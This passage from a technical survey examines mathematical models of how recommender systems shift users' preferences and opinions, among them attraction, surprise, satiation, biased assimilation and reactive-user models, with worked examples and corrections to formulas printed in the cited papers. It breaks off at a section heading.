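Operant conditioning is the tendency to repeat behaviour that brings rewards and avoid behaviour that brings punishment. In B. F. Skinner's classic experiment, a hungry rat got food when it pressed a button and a small shock when it didn't, and it pressed more and more often. In Curmei and colleagues' version for recommenders, content that is better than the user has come to expect attracts her, and content that is worse repels her. Stated correctly, the rule is

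s(t) = (2/π)·arctan(r(t) − r̄(t)),

u(t+1) = u(t) + γ|s(t)|·(sgn(s(t))·v − u(t)).

Here r(t) is her rating of the current item, and r̄(t) is an average of her past ratings in which a factor δ gives older ratings less weight. The surprise s lies between −1 and 1. She moves towards v after a good surprise and towards −v after a bad one.

The paper's printed formula subtracts the new rating from the average, which would move users' preferences away from content they unexpectedly enjoyed. This contradicts the surrounding text and the paper's description of its simulations. The formula also omits the factor 2/π, so the arctangent's limits are about ±1.57 instead of the ±1 that the paper states. This error matters less because it changes only the size of the steps.

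Under a greedy policy, preferences oscillate. The user starts with low expectations, so the first recommendation pleasantly surprises her and draws her towards the item. Her score for it rises, so the recommender shows it again and she likes it more. Her expectations rise until the item no longer surprises her, and then a little noise in her rating is enough to disappoint her.

The disappointment moves her preferences much further than a good surprise of the same size would. Suppose there is only one dimension, the item is at 1 and she is at 0.9. A good surprise moves her some fraction of the 0.1 between her and the item, while a bad one moves her the same fraction of the 1.9 between her and −1, which is 19 times as far. Her rating falls, her expectations lag behind, and the next showing disappoints her more. This continues until her preferences are near zero and she is bored with everything.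 Once her expectations have fallen far enough, some item surprises her again and the cycle restarts. Most softmax policies produced milder swings of the same kind, and a lower δ, meaning a shorter memory, made them more frequent.

Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such oscillations. They say the reason may be that nobody has studied softmax recommendation as a stimulus, or that the formula is wrong. I lean towards the formula being wrong, since the collapse depends on the exaggerated effect of disappointment, which no experiment they cite measured. They also acknowledge that behaviourists studied what animals and people do and treated the mind as a black box, so a rule about preferences needs an additional assumption. In the consumer experiment they cite, many subjects chose between two online shops in line with the prices, shipping costs and delivery times that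 the experimenters had set, but people with completely fixed preferences would do that too.

### Quality and entrenchment in Google's simulators

In the worked example for RecSim NG by Mladenov and colleagues, the direction of movement depends on the quality q of the consumed item:

u(t+1) = u(t) + λq(v − u(t)) + noise,

where λ is the user's sensitivity. A good item attracts and a bad one repels, much as under the surprise rule, except that quality belongs to the item and doesn't depend on what the user has come to expect. When q is negative, her distance from the item grows in proportion to its present size. If λq is −0.1, the distance grows by 10% each time and doubles in about seven items. The user in this example has to consume something from every list, so a recommender with only bad items to offer could push her preferences away without limit.

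The older RecSim uses a rule that *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) sets out in detail. The user has an interest I between −1 and 1 in each topic. When she consumes an item, her interest in its topic changes by

Δ(I) = y(1 − |I|)(1 − I),

upwards with probability (1 + I)/2 and downwards otherwise. The experiments use y = 0.3. An interest of 0.5 therefore moves by 0.075, rising to 0.575 three times in four and falling to 0.425 the rest of the time.

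Both that paper and the RecSim paper by Ie, Hsu and colleagues print −I where this formula has (1 − I). With −I, a neutral interest would never change and an "increase" would shrink a positive interest, but according to the text, neutral interests change more than entrenched ones. *Batch-Constrained Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Session-based Recommendation* (2020) uses (1 − I), which matches that description.

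On average, the rule strengthens a user's existing interest or aversion, as biased assimilation does in models of opinion. A user who kept consuming a single topic would end up close to 1 or −1 and then hardly move. If she starts neutral, her first step is 0.3 up or down with equal probability, so which end she reaches depends largely on chance.

In the 2019 experiments, moving these interests toward topics with better items could increase engagement, because high-quality items used up less of the user's limited session time. The best policy trained for long-term engagement achieved 9.7% more of it than random recommendations, compared with 4.5% more for a policy that considered only the immediate response. Part of this gain may have come from picking better items, since the experiments don't isolate the effect of changed interests. Ie and colleagues offer no psychological evidence for the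 rule. They describe their user models as illustrations and do not advocate using them as benchmarks.

### Return to a baseline

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of happiness to return to its usual level after a change. Curmei and colleagues represent it as

u(t+1) = u(t) + γ(ū − u(t)),

where ū is a fixed baseline. The shown item doesn't appear in the formula, so this rule on its own produces no induced drift, and the user approaches ū under every policy.

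The classic evidence is Philip Brickman's work on lottery winners and people with paraplegia. Curmei and colleagues summarise it as finding that major life events had a negligible effect on happiness. They also collect several smaller experiments, all with 100-point scales. Students who stuck a sticker of their choice on an everyday object were 4.5 points less happy with it three days later. Enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute into it. Paintings lost about 12 points over three viewings of 15 seconds, and images from a web search lost between 1.75 and 7.75 points over six viewings of ten seconds.

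These effects are large for such short exposures, but they fit the formula poorly. The experiments measured how people tired of a particular thing during exposure to it. In the formula, a user's tastes return to what they were regardless of what she is looking at, so she comes to like an item more if she currently likes it less than she used to. Brickman's subjects are also weak evidence for the formula, since a person's happiness can return to its old level while her tastes stay changed.

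The experiments on paintings and songs also point the opposite way from those on mere exposure, in which repetition increased liking. Both results could be right for different material or different gaps between exposures. But a researcher who picks one of the two rules decides in advance whether repetition makes a user like something more or less.

### Satiation

A rule for tiring of particular things comes from Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*. A bandit, in this field, is a problem in which a decision-maker repeatedly picks one of several options and collects a reward. Here the options are items, and the reward is the user's enjoyment. Each item k has a satiation level s, which starts at zero and changes by

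s(t+1) = ρ(s(t) + c(t)) + noise,

where c(t) is 1 if she consumes the item in round t and 0 if she doesn't, and ρ is the share of satiation that carries over to the next round. Her enjoyment of the item is b − λs, where b is its base value and λ is the strength of the effect.

With repetition, enjoyment falls by ever smaller amounts and levels off at b − λρ/(1 − ρ). When she stops, it rises back towards b. Liu and colleagues give two examples, both with a base value of b = 3. With ρ = 0.5 and λ = 3, endless repetition lowers enjoyment to 0. With ρ = 0.8 and λ = 1.5, it lowers enjoyment to −3, so she would prefer no recommendation if that is worth 0 to her.

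Studies in psychology and marketing going back to the 1960s found that consumers switch brands even when price, design and promotion are accounted for, and satiation is one explanation. The model reproduces this switching. If all items have the same parameters and there is no noise, a greedy policy cycles through them in order, and Liu and colleagues prove that no policy does better. A greedy policy therefore gives a user variety under satiation, though it keeps her on one item under attraction. When items differ, a greedy policy can do worse than one that plans ahead, because it is sometimes better to hold back a favourite for a round so that the user's interest in it recovers.

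Satiation counts as preference drift under the definition used here, because s is hidden and helps determine how much the user values an item. But it is temporary, and b never changes. A researcher who measured a user's preferences right after a binge would record a shift that would disappear after a few days' rest.

### The same recommendations under three rules

Suppose our user receives and consumes the political interview three times, then the match report. She starts with a score of 1 for sport and 0.5 for politics. We set γ to 0.2 for both attraction and the return to a baseline. For the return to a baseline, we also suppose that an election has temporarily raised her interest in politics from its usual 0.1. For satiation, her starting scores are the base values, with ρ = 0.5, λ = 0.2 and no noise.

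| | Start | After interview 1 | After interview 2 | After interview 3 | After match report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attraction: politics | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Attraction: sport | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Baseline: politics | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Baseline: sport | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Satiation: politics | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
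| Satiation: sport | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Under the logit model, the probability that she would choose the interview over the other item is 38% at the start. After three interviews, it is 56% under attraction and about a third under either satiation or the return to a baseline. These last two rules are almost indistinguishable at that point, but they differ after the match report, because her interest in politics recovers during the break under satiation and keeps falling under the return to a baseline. A researcher could therefore learn little about which of the two is at work from data in which a recommender repeats the same kind of item without a break.

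### Exposure or consumption

Curmei and colleagues note that their rules do not distinguish between seeing an item and consuming it. In T-RECS and both of Google's examples, only consumption moves preferences. Seeing and consuming have different effects when a list holds more than one item. If our user sees a list that is half sport and half politics, attraction by exposure pulls her preferences towards (0.5, 0.5). Attraction by consumption pulls them, on average, towards (0.62, 0.38), because 62% of her picks are sport. If the list stays balanced, her preferences approach an even split in both cases, but more slowly when consumption moves them.

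The choice between exposure and consumption as the cause of preference change determines which remedies for harm can work. If exposure is the cause, a harmful headline can change a user who never clicks on it, and removing it from her recommendations protects her. If consumption is the cause, a headline she doesn't click has no effect, but an item she finds on her own changes her as much as a recommended one would. Research on mere exposure gives some support to exposure as the cause, because it includes banner advertisements, which people see without consuming anything. The experiments on songs and paintings concern something closer to consumption. A simulation could include both effects with different strengths, as Curmei and colleagues suggest.

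### Step size and time

Under attraction with γ = 0.1, less than half of a user's original preferences remain after seven exposures, and only 0.5% remain after fifty. A user could watch fifty short videos in one evening. With γ = 0.001, fifty exposures would replace about 5% of the original preferences.

Field evidence suggests that real changes can be slow. In the RecSim paper, Ie and colleagues cite two studies. Hohnhold and co-authors found that the quality and number of advertisements changed how people responded to advertising over months, and another study found that more diverse recommendations on YouTube changed engagement similarly slowly. Neither study measured tastes directly, but both make a complete change in one evening seem unlikely.

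When a simulation combines several rules, their relative step sizes can determine the resulting behaviour. Curmei and colleagues mixed attraction with surprise and got trajectories that resembled those from attraction alone. When they halved the strength of attraction, the oscillations came back.

T-RECS skips any step in which no user interacts with anything, so its steps do not represent equal amounts of time. This does not matter for a rule that responds only to items. But satiation wears off with time, and a simulated user's satiation would not fade overnight unless the researcher added a clock.

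### An anchor to the original preferences

Under attraction alone, a user has no lasting tastes of her own. Given enough rounds, a recommender can move her to any item in the catalogue, and if it then stops, she stays there. Adding the return to a baseline changes both results. If the recommender repeats one item v, with step size γ₁ for attraction and γ₂ for the return, her preferences settle at

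(γ₁v + γ₂ū) / (γ₁ + γ₂).

With step sizes γ₁ = 0.1 and γ₂ = 0.01, the user settles 91% of the way from her baseline ū to the item. With equal step sizes, she settles halfway. When the recommendations end, she returns to ū.

The ratio of the two step sizes therefore caps the shift that this recommender can cause, and the anchor makes the shift reversible. In Curmei and colleagues' simulations, which used those values, the return to a baseline biased the trajectories but did not overwhelm the other effects. If they had set both step sizes to 0.1, the return to baseline would have had far more influence. The psychological experiments they review do not establish which ratio is right.

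### Growth without limit

Curmei and colleagues prove that any mixture of their three rules keeps preferences bounded if the step sizes sum to at most 1. Each step moves the user's preferences part of the way towards an item, the opposite of an item, or her baseline, so they never leave the region enclosed by these points and her starting preferences.

Other models have no such limit. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) study degeneracy, in which users' interests can move ever further from where they began. They separate the effect of the user's own dynamics (the echo chamber) from the effect of the recommender (the filter bubble). In Lucherini and colleagues' summary, the distance between initial and final interests measures the echo chamber and the speed of degeneracy measures the filter bubble.

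Curmei and colleagues object that the model implausibly predicts unbounded interest in one type of content. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) criticize the same model for assuming that the recommender shows every item infinitely often and for not describing how it chooses items. They also object that the model treats items as unrelated, so a user's reaction to one football video carries no information about their reaction to the next, whereas real recommenders depend on such similarities.

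Their own model uses a matrix-factorisation recommender. For each item, the recommender has a score z and predicts that the user will like the item with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The true probability differs from the prediction by

γ·a·r(z), with r(z) = 2.33·z·exp(−z²),

where a is 1 − p for positive scores and p for negative ones, and γ is the user's sensitivity. She likes an item a little more than predicted if its score is positive and a little less if it is negative.

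The recommender's corrections therefore change the preference it predicts. With γ = 0.5 and a score of 0.5, the recommender predicts a 62% chance that she will like the item, but the true chance is 79%. If it learns this and corrects its score, the chance rises to 85%, and after the next correction to 86%. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, on average over the possible recommendations, the recommender's estimated preference vector grows longer at every step, as long as the item vectors span every dimension. The estimate stays fixed only if it is a vector of zeros, and any disturbance moves it away from zero.

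The growth here is in the estimate, since the user's true liking is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Growth also becomes extremely slow at high scores, where r(z) is almost zero. At a score of 3, where the prediction is already 95%, the remaining gap is about 0.002 percentage points.

A more serious objection from Curmei and colleagues is that, in this model, the recommender's estimate directly changes the user's preferences. If the recommender raises its score for an item the user has never seen, she starts to like that item more. Kalimeris and colleagues describe the drift as a response to recommended content, but their formula does not include what the user has seen.

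Unlimited growth in a preference score need not produce absurd behaviour. If our user's preferences grew tenfold, from (1, 0.5) to (10, 5), she would choose sport over the other item 99.3% of the time instead of 62%, and further growth would hardly change her choices. A bounded rule, in turn, does not guarantee plausible behaviour. Curmei and colleagues reject models in which a user ends up consuming one type of content almost all the time, yet under their own attraction rule a greedy recommender shows the user a single item forever. A bound on the preference vector does not prevent this outcome, but satiation, an anchor or a more exploratory policy would.

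Models without a limit can also show what speeds up or slows down the narrowing, even though their end point is not credible. In simulations by Kalimeris and colleagues, recommendations for users with an initial taste for problematic items concentrated on those items even when they made up only 0.1% of the catalogue. Ordinary items that matched the users' starting tastes led to the problematic ones. The concentration was weaker when the recommender updated its estimates more slowly.

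Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment on Facebook, with 37,000 users each in the treatment and control groups. Videos with borderline nudity had averaged more than 25% of what these users saw over a week. For the treatment group, Facebook multiplied the ranking scores of such videos by 0.1. Users in this group saw progressively fewer of them than the control group did, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The result is stronger evidence for the remedy than for the model, because users with fixed preferences would have reacted the same way if they had been shown more of these videos than they wanted.

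## Models in which recommendations and opinions shape each other

An update rule describes how content changes a user's preferences, but the recommender also keeps learning from her as they change. The user who clicked on a political interview three times by chance made her recommender's estimate of her interests wrong. If she then comes to like what the recommender shows her, her interests can change to match that estimate. Mathematical models of this loop often reduce preferences to an opinion, a single number from −1 (fully against a proposal, for example) to 1 (fully for it).

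### A single opinion

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, model one reader of a news aggregator. In each round she gets one article p, which argues either for the proposal (+1) or against it (−1). Her opinion o then becomes

o(t+1) = α·o(0) + β·o(t) + γ·p(t).

The weights α, β and γ apply respectively to her original opinion, her present opinion and the article. None is negative, and they add up to 1. The rule therefore pulls her opinion both toward the article and back toward her original opinion.

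The reader clicks on an article with probability ½ + ½·o·p, so a reader with opinion o = 0.4 clicks on 70% of favourable articles (p = 1) and 30% of opposing ones (p = −1). The recommender first shows her one article from each side. After that, it shows the side whose articles she has clicked on at the higher rate with probability 1 − ε and the other side with probability ε. If the rates tie, it shows each side with equal probability. Most of the simulations use ε = 0.05.

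In a typical run, one side takes the lead and keeps it. If that is the favourable side, the average article has the value (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε. In the steady state her average opinion no longer changes, so o = α·o(0) + β·o + γ(1 − 2ε). Because 1 − β equals α + γ, this gives

o₊ = [α·o(0) + γ(1 − 2ε)] / (α + γ).

If the opposing side leads, the second term in the bracket changes sign, which gives o₋. The long-run gap between users steered to opposite sides is then

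o₊ − o₋ = 2γ/(α + γ) · (1 − 2ε).

The reader's original opinion cancels out of the gap, and for a given α and γ the gap doesn't depend on β either. With α = γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the gap is 2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9, on a scale of width 2. A reader who starts at 0.3 ends up at 0.6 on average if favourable articles take the lead, and at −0.3 if opposing ones do.

Luck can decide which side leads. A lead lasts only if it moves her opinion to the same side, and Rossi and colleagues show that a lead for either side can do this if her original opinion lies between −(γ/α)(1 − 2ε) and (γ/α)(1 − 2ε), or between −0.9 and 0.9 with the weights above. Once the reader from the example has moved to −0.3, she clicks on 65% of opposing articles and 35% of favourable ones, so opposing articles have the higher click rate in the recommender's records. But she clicks on only 63.5% of all articles, compared with 77%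 if the favourable side had taken the lead. Showing her an occasional favourable article is unlikely to reveal this, because she would warm to such articles only after a long run of them.

Rossi and colleagues count an opinion as more extreme if its average over the run is further from zero than the original opinion, as it was in most of their runs. To isolate the effect of personalisation, they compare the personalised recommender with one that picks sides at random. Random articles would move the same reader from 0.3 to 0.15, because equal numbers from both sides pull her towards the middle. If she ends at 0.6 with personalised recommendations, she is 0.3 above where she began and 0.45 above where the random recommender would have left her.

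If a reader's opinion starts at zero, the recommender can gain clicks from her only by changing that opinion. While she is neutral, she clicks on half of the items she is shown, whichever side they favour. Once her opinion has moved to 0.45 in either direction, she clicks on 70%. With α = γ, the gain in her click rate equals the square of the shift in her opinion. Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.25 would reduce the shift from 0.45 to 0.25, but it would cut the gain from 20 percentage points to 6. In a simulation with fixed preferences, the same recommender would appear to do this reader no harm and to gain no clicks from her.

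The model assumes that a headline shifts a reader's opinion whether or not she clicks on it. Rossi and colleagues consider this conservative, because if only the articles she read could shift her opinion, her own bias in choosing them would add to the recommender's. The assumption that every article sits at one end of the opinion scale or the other matters more. A reader cannot become more extreme than the content, but all of the content is already as extreme as the scale allows.

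*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026), a tutorial that applies control theory (the mathematics of steering systems through feedback), describes a smaller version of the loop without the pull of the original opinion. Opinions run from 0 to 1, and the recommender shows content at 1 to everyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. One group starts between 0.5 and 0.7 and another between 0.3 and 0.5, and the two end up at opposite ends of the scale.

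As a simple remedy, De Pasquale and colleagues replace a fraction ε of the recommendations with content drawn at random from the whole scale. In their simulations, more random content lowered both polarisation and engagement. Small amounts have little effect, though. With ε = 0.2, a user who stays above the midpoint gets content that averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and her opinion moves toward that value. De Pasquale and colleagues expect better results from a ranking that must include every viewpoint but picks items that otherwise suit the user. They also warn that people sometimes engage with content because it enrages them. A recommender designed to increase engagement could then do so by showing people content they oppose, but the model leaves out this effect.

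### Biased assimilation

In the models above, every article draws the reader towards it. Under biased assimilation, content she agrees with draws her closer and content she disagrees with pushes her further away. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study the rule

p(t+1) ∝ p(t) + η·(p(t)·q)·q,

where p is the user's preference vector, q is the item's vector and η is her sensitivity. The sign ∝ means that the result is rescaled to length 1, so only the direction of her preferences matters.

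If η is 0.1 and a user has preferences (1, 0.5) for sport and politics, each political interview, (0, 1), multiplies her politics entry by 1.1 before the rescaling. After eight interviews, she prefers politics to sport. If she had started with a slight dislike of politics, at −0.05, the interviews would have multiplied that dislike instead, and after enough of them it would have dominated her preferences.

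Hązła and co-authors proposed this rule in 2019 to study audiences who all receive the same content. They found that such an audience splits into two opposed camps, even if the content is random. Personalisation changes the outcome because each user can get an item she already leans towards. If the recommender keeps repeating that item, her preferences converge to it quickly, and the tangent of the angle between her vector and the item's shrinks by a factor of 1 + η with each repetition.

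This makes high ratings very easy to achieve. The recommender only needs to find one item that the user likes slightly, because recommending it repeatedly will make it her favourite. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total shortfall from perfect ratings then stays below a fixed limit, however long the process runs. If users behaved this way, high ratings would be poor evidence that a recommender had learned what they wanted.

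Dean and Morgenstern identify a harm they call mode collapse, a local loss of variety, which they distinguish from polarisation. If a million users each keep getting the best match from a catalogue of 50 items, they end up with at most 50 different sets of preferences. The result depends on users growing to like an item more when they are shown one they already like. Dean and Morgenstern note that boredom would work in the opposite direction.

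### Leaving preferences nearly unchanged

Dean and Morgenstern therefore propose that the recommender aim instead to keep p(t)·p(0), the match between the user's present and original preferences, close to 1. Always showing her the nearest item fails, because she converges to that item. They pick items at random, with probabilities chosen so that the items' pulls on her preferences balance.

Suppose the catalogue contains the match report, (1, 0), and a story about public money for stadiums, (0.6, 0.8). Our user's direction lies halfway between them. If the recommender shows each item half the time, the report moves her towards sport and the story moves her towards politics, so on average her direction doesn't change.

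For larger catalogues, the method uses the matrix

Σ = a₁q₁q₁ᵀ + a₂q₂q₂ᵀ + …,

where aᵢ is the probability of showing item i. The recommender chooses the probabilities so that the direction this matrix stretches most, its dominant eigenvector, is the user's original direction. In the example, the matrix stretches her direction by a factor of 0.8 and the perpendicular one by 0.2, so any chance movement away from her original preferences tends to fade.

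This works only if the catalogue is varied enough. With only the match report and the interview, no mix would hold her preferences in place. An uneven mix would draw her towards pure sport or pure politics, and an even one would stretch all directions equally, so nothing would bring her back after a chance movement. In general, the recommender must be able to build her preference vector by adding positive amounts of the item vectors, after reversing those of items she dislikes. It must also do this without relying too heavily on items that match her poorly.

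The guarantee also requires the user's sensitivity to fall over time, as η/(t + s), where t counts the recommendations and a larger s means smaller steps from the start. With constant sensitivity, her preferences would never settle, although they could stay close to the target if the steps were small. In a simulation with 100 trials, the method brought preferences close to a chosen target. The proved bound is much weaker. It rules nothing out until after about 29s recommendations, and the theorem requires s to be large.

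The method also requires the user's original preferences. A recommender has to infer these from ratings, and each recommendation changes the next rating. Suppose our user, with her vector rescaled to length 1 and η = 0.1, sees the match report and then the interview. She rates them 0.894 and 0.414, but she would have rated the interview 0.447 if she had seen it first. A recommender that treated her preferences as fixed would underestimate her original interest in politics, while one that used the update rule could correct for the change.

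Dean and Morgenstern prove that such a correction is possible in principle if the items shown together span every dimension of the preference vector. In that case, no other starting vector close to the true one would produce the same ratings, though a distant one might. The proof assumes exact ratings, known item vectors and a known update rule, including the sensitivity. Dean and Morgenstern leave a method for noisy ratings to future work.

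### Which populations polarise

*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) extends the loop to 500 users and up to 21 content stances, evenly spaced from −1 to 1. A user can like a video, dislike it or do neither. She watches a larger share of it if its stance is on her side of zero, and the longer she watches, the more it shifts her opinion. The recommender favours stances that she has liked and watched, as well as those recently liked across all users.

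They measure polarisation by dispersion, which is twice the average distance between a user's opinion and the population's mean, and radicalisation by the average squared opinion. The two measures can give opposite results. If every user held the opinion 1, dispersion would be zero but radicalisation would be at its maximum.

They compared a population clustered around neutral with one that already had two opposing peaks, and ran each setting 50 times. With 21 stances, the neutral population became more polarised and more radicalised as the recommender concentrated more on its top-scoring content. At the high end, dispersion rose by about 34% and radicalisation by about 69%. In the two-peaked population, both measures fell slightly.

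Davidson and Ye conclude that neutral populations are more susceptible, but the percentage rises start from different levels. The spread of the starting opinions implies initial radicalisation of about 0.14 in the neutral population and 0.27 in the two-peaked one. A 69% rise takes the neutral population to about 0.24, still below the two-peaked population's starting level.

The number of stances mattered more. With only two stances, −1 and 1, as in the model of Rossi and colleagues, both populations became much more polarised and radicalised, and users liked over 90% of what they saw. Adding a neutral stance reversed the result. The neutral content went viral, and opinions gathered around it. With 11 or more stances, most users saw content close to their existing opinion and changed little.

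Two features of the model help neutral content moderate users' opinions. First, the formula for watching makes every user watch half of a neutral video, whatever her opinion. A user who saw only neutral videos would settle at about 18% of her original opinion. Second, the recommender rewards popularity, and both starting populations are centred on zero, so a neutral stance is the most likely to become popular. When Davidson and Ye varied the weight on popularity, polarisation rose at weights below one half and fell sharply above it. In a population centred on 0.6, the most popular stance might well be near 0.6, and dispersion could then fall without opinions becoming more moderate.

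The steps are also very large. A user at 0.5 who gets a video at 1 watches 92% of it and moves to 0.92 in one step. Davidson and Ye repeated the simulations with much less susceptible users and found smaller effects with a similar pattern.

A population measure can also miss induced drift entirely. Davidson and Ye cite a 2023 model by Lanzetti and co-authors in which the recommender can offer any stance. In that model, recommendations changed individual users' opinions, but the distribution of opinions in the population stayed the same.

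### Users who cut back

The users in these models never try to protect their opinions, but in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) let users reduce their use of the recommender when they notice their opinions changing. A recommendation moves a user's opinion only if she clicks on it. Otherwise, her opinion moves back towards its starting point. They measure harm as the distance between her final and original opinions, which she weighs against her enjoyment of the content.

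In the main example, a user's opinion starts at −1 and the platform always recommends content at 1. If she always clicks, her opinion ends at 0.375, so she mildly supports what she once opposed. If she clicks less and less until she stops, her opinion returns to −1, but she gets nothing from the platform. Under the third policy, she divides time into blocks of eight rounds and clicks only during the first part of each block. She shortens that part whenever she ends a block more than 0.1 from her original opinion. This keeps her within the limit at the end of each block and gives her the highest utility of the three policies.

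However, the limit applies only at the end of a block. With the weights in the example, the user settles into two clicks followed by six rounds of rest. The two clicks move her opinion from −1 to about 0.3, and the rest brings it back. A researcher who looked only at the ends of blocks would report almost no drift, even though her opinion changes sign in every block. The limit comes from the assumption that opinions recover quickly once the user stops clicking.

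In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), Mollabagher and Naghizadeh add friends and random clicking. Whenever the user's opinion is further from her original one than her limit allows, she divides her probability of clicking by a fixed number, and she never raises it. They prove that the probability falls to zero if constant clicking would have moved her opinion past her limit, so the cautious user eventually gives up the platform's recommendations.

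Even if she never clicks on anything, the platform affects her through other people. Suppose that all her friends also started at −1 and always click, and that the other weights are as before. Her friends end up at 0.375. If she is influenced only by them and by her original opinion, she settles at about −0.39. Abstaining avoids a little over half of the shift, assuming that her friends influence her just as much when she stays away from the platform. A user who ignores every recommendation is therefore not an unaffected comparison for measuring induced drift.

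### Objectives that reward extreme opinions

A natural way to balance engagement against polarisation is to give the recommender an objective that rewards the first and penalises the second. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, examine when such an objective fails. Engagement in their model is the product of the user's opinion x and the recommended stance u. The objective also penalises polarisation, departures from the opinions people would hold without recommendations, strong recommendations, mismatches between u and x, and differences between what neighbours are shown.

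The problem is easiest to see with one user and one topic, when her opinion without recommendations would be zero. The platform then minimises a cost of the form

qx² − 2sxu + ru²,

where q combines the weights on polarisation, departure and mismatch, s is half the engagement weight plus the mismatch weight, and r combines the weights on strong recommendations and mismatch. For a given opinion, the cheapest recommendation is u = sx/r, which leaves a cost of (q − s²/r)x². If the bracket is positive, extreme opinions cost the platform something. If it is negative, the platform profits from them despite the penalty on polarisation.

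Suppose the weights on polarisation, mismatch and strong recommendations are all 1, and the weight on departure is zero. Then q and r are both 2, and the bracket turns negative once the engagement weight exceeds 2. Mariano and Frasca derive corresponding conditions for many users and topics and propose them as guardrails for choosing the weights. Violating these conditions does not make a failure certain, but the objective no longer rules one out.

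One of their examples lies on the boundary, where rewards and penalties cancel. The platform's objective reduces to minimizing (u − ηx)², where u is the recommendation, x is the user's opinion, and η is greater than 2. If η is 3, the platform achieves a perfect score by always recommending content three times as extreme as the user's current opinion, and her opinion grows without limit. Another example has no best policy. The platform can always improve its score by letting an opinion return to neutral more slowly, but never letting it return gives a worse score.

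A third example has ten connected users and two topics. On the first topic, the differences between users stay bounded while their average opinion grows without limit. Dispersion, as Davidson and Ye define it, would hardly reflect this growth. Mariano and Frasca's "polarisation" penalty does reflect it, because the penalty is a weighted sum of squared opinions, which is closer to Davidson and Ye's radicalisation. The penalty does not prevent the growth because its weight is too small relative to the others.

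Unlimited growth is possible only because the model puts no bounds on opinions or on the available content. If the scale ran from −1 to 1, the same weights would presumably push people's opinions to the ends and keep them there. Mariano and Frasca do not model limits on what the platform can recommend and leave them to future work.

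## How changing preferences alter the harm attributed to a recommender

In the opinion models, harm depended on where a user's opinion ended up. Chee and colleagues measure it as the probability that a user consumes an item labelled harmful. Under this measure, preference drift can reverse the ranking of two recommenders. If preferences are fixed, the list that earns the most clicks is also the safest. But if preferences move towards what the user consumes, a list she likes less at first can end up with more clicks and less harm.

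### Clicks and harm with fixed preferences

In this model, as before, the user can reach a harmful item only by organic choice. Let S be the sum of exp(u·w) over the items w on the list, and c the weight of ignoring it. Then

clicks = S / (c + S),

harm = c / (c + S) × h(u),

where h(u) is the harmful items' share of the total weight of the catalogue. It is the probability that an organic choice lands on something harmful. It depends on the user's preferences u but not on the list.

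Harm is therefore (1 − clicks) × h(u). If u is fixed, so is h(u), and the only way to reduce harm is to keep the user on the list. The recommender's objective is clicks − λ × harm, where λ is the harm penalty, and substituting gives

clicks × (1 + λh) − λh.

The platform's objective rises with clicks for every penalty weight λ ≥ 0. For a list of a given length, clicks are highest when the list holds the items with the highest scores. The most-liked safe items are therefore the best list whatever the penalty, which is Chee and colleagues' first theorem. A platform that cares only about engagement would show the same list as one that cares a great deal about harm.

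### Adding drift

Chee and colleagues then let the user's preferences move towards the item she picks, which is the attraction rule, while an anchor pulls them back to her inherent preferences u₀:

u(t+1) = (1 − α − β)·u(t) + α·v(t) + β·u₀.

Here v(t) is the item she picks in round t, from the list or by organic choice, α is the strength of attraction and β the strength of the anchor. To find the steady state, v(t) gives way to v̄(u), the average item that a user with preferences u would pick. At a steady state,

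u* = [α·v̄(u*) + β·u₀] / (α + β).

The unknown u* appears on both sides of the equation because the user's preferences determine what she picks, and her picks determine her preferences. The list also affects her preferences through v̄, so the harmful share h is no longer fixed. A list can therefore change harm by changing what she picks when she ignores it.

### A worked example with three films

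Suppose a single number describes how violent a film is. A thriller is at 1, a comedy is at −2, and a film with a harm label is at 2. Each round, the recommender shows either the thriller or the comedy. The user's inherent and initial preferences are both 0.2, a slight taste for violence. Let c = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.05.

| | Preference | Clicks | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thriller, fixed preference | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
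| Comedy, fixed preference | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Thriller, steady state | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Comedy, steady state from 0.2 | −1.80 | 0.97 | 0.00002 |
| Comedy, steady state from 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.05 | 0.78 |

With fixed preferences the thriller wins on both counts, as the theorem requires. At the steady state the comedy wins on both.

The thriller's harm hardly changes because two large changes nearly cancel. As she comes to like thrillers, the probability that she ignores the list falls from 45% to 25%. Her taste for violence also grows, so the probability that an organic choice is the harmful film rises from 44% to 74%. With the comedy, both probabilities fall. She ends up ignoring the list less than 3% of the time, and when she does, she almost never chooses the harmful film.

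The last row shows the same recommender and a user with the same inherent preference, but whose current preference is 1.5. She ignores the comedy 95% of the time and mostly picks the harmful film, which keeps her preference at that level. If her preference started below about 0.59, the comedy would draw it down to −1.80, while from a starting point above that it would drift up to 1.50.

The best policy therefore depends on what the user was recommended before. A user who has reached the thriller's steady state, 1.09, is already past the threshold of 0.59. If the platform learned about drift at that point and switched her to the comedy, her harm would rise from 0.19 to 0.78. In this example the thriller takes an average user past 0.59 within two rounds, so the platform would have had very little time to switch before then.

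### Why improving the list in stages can fail

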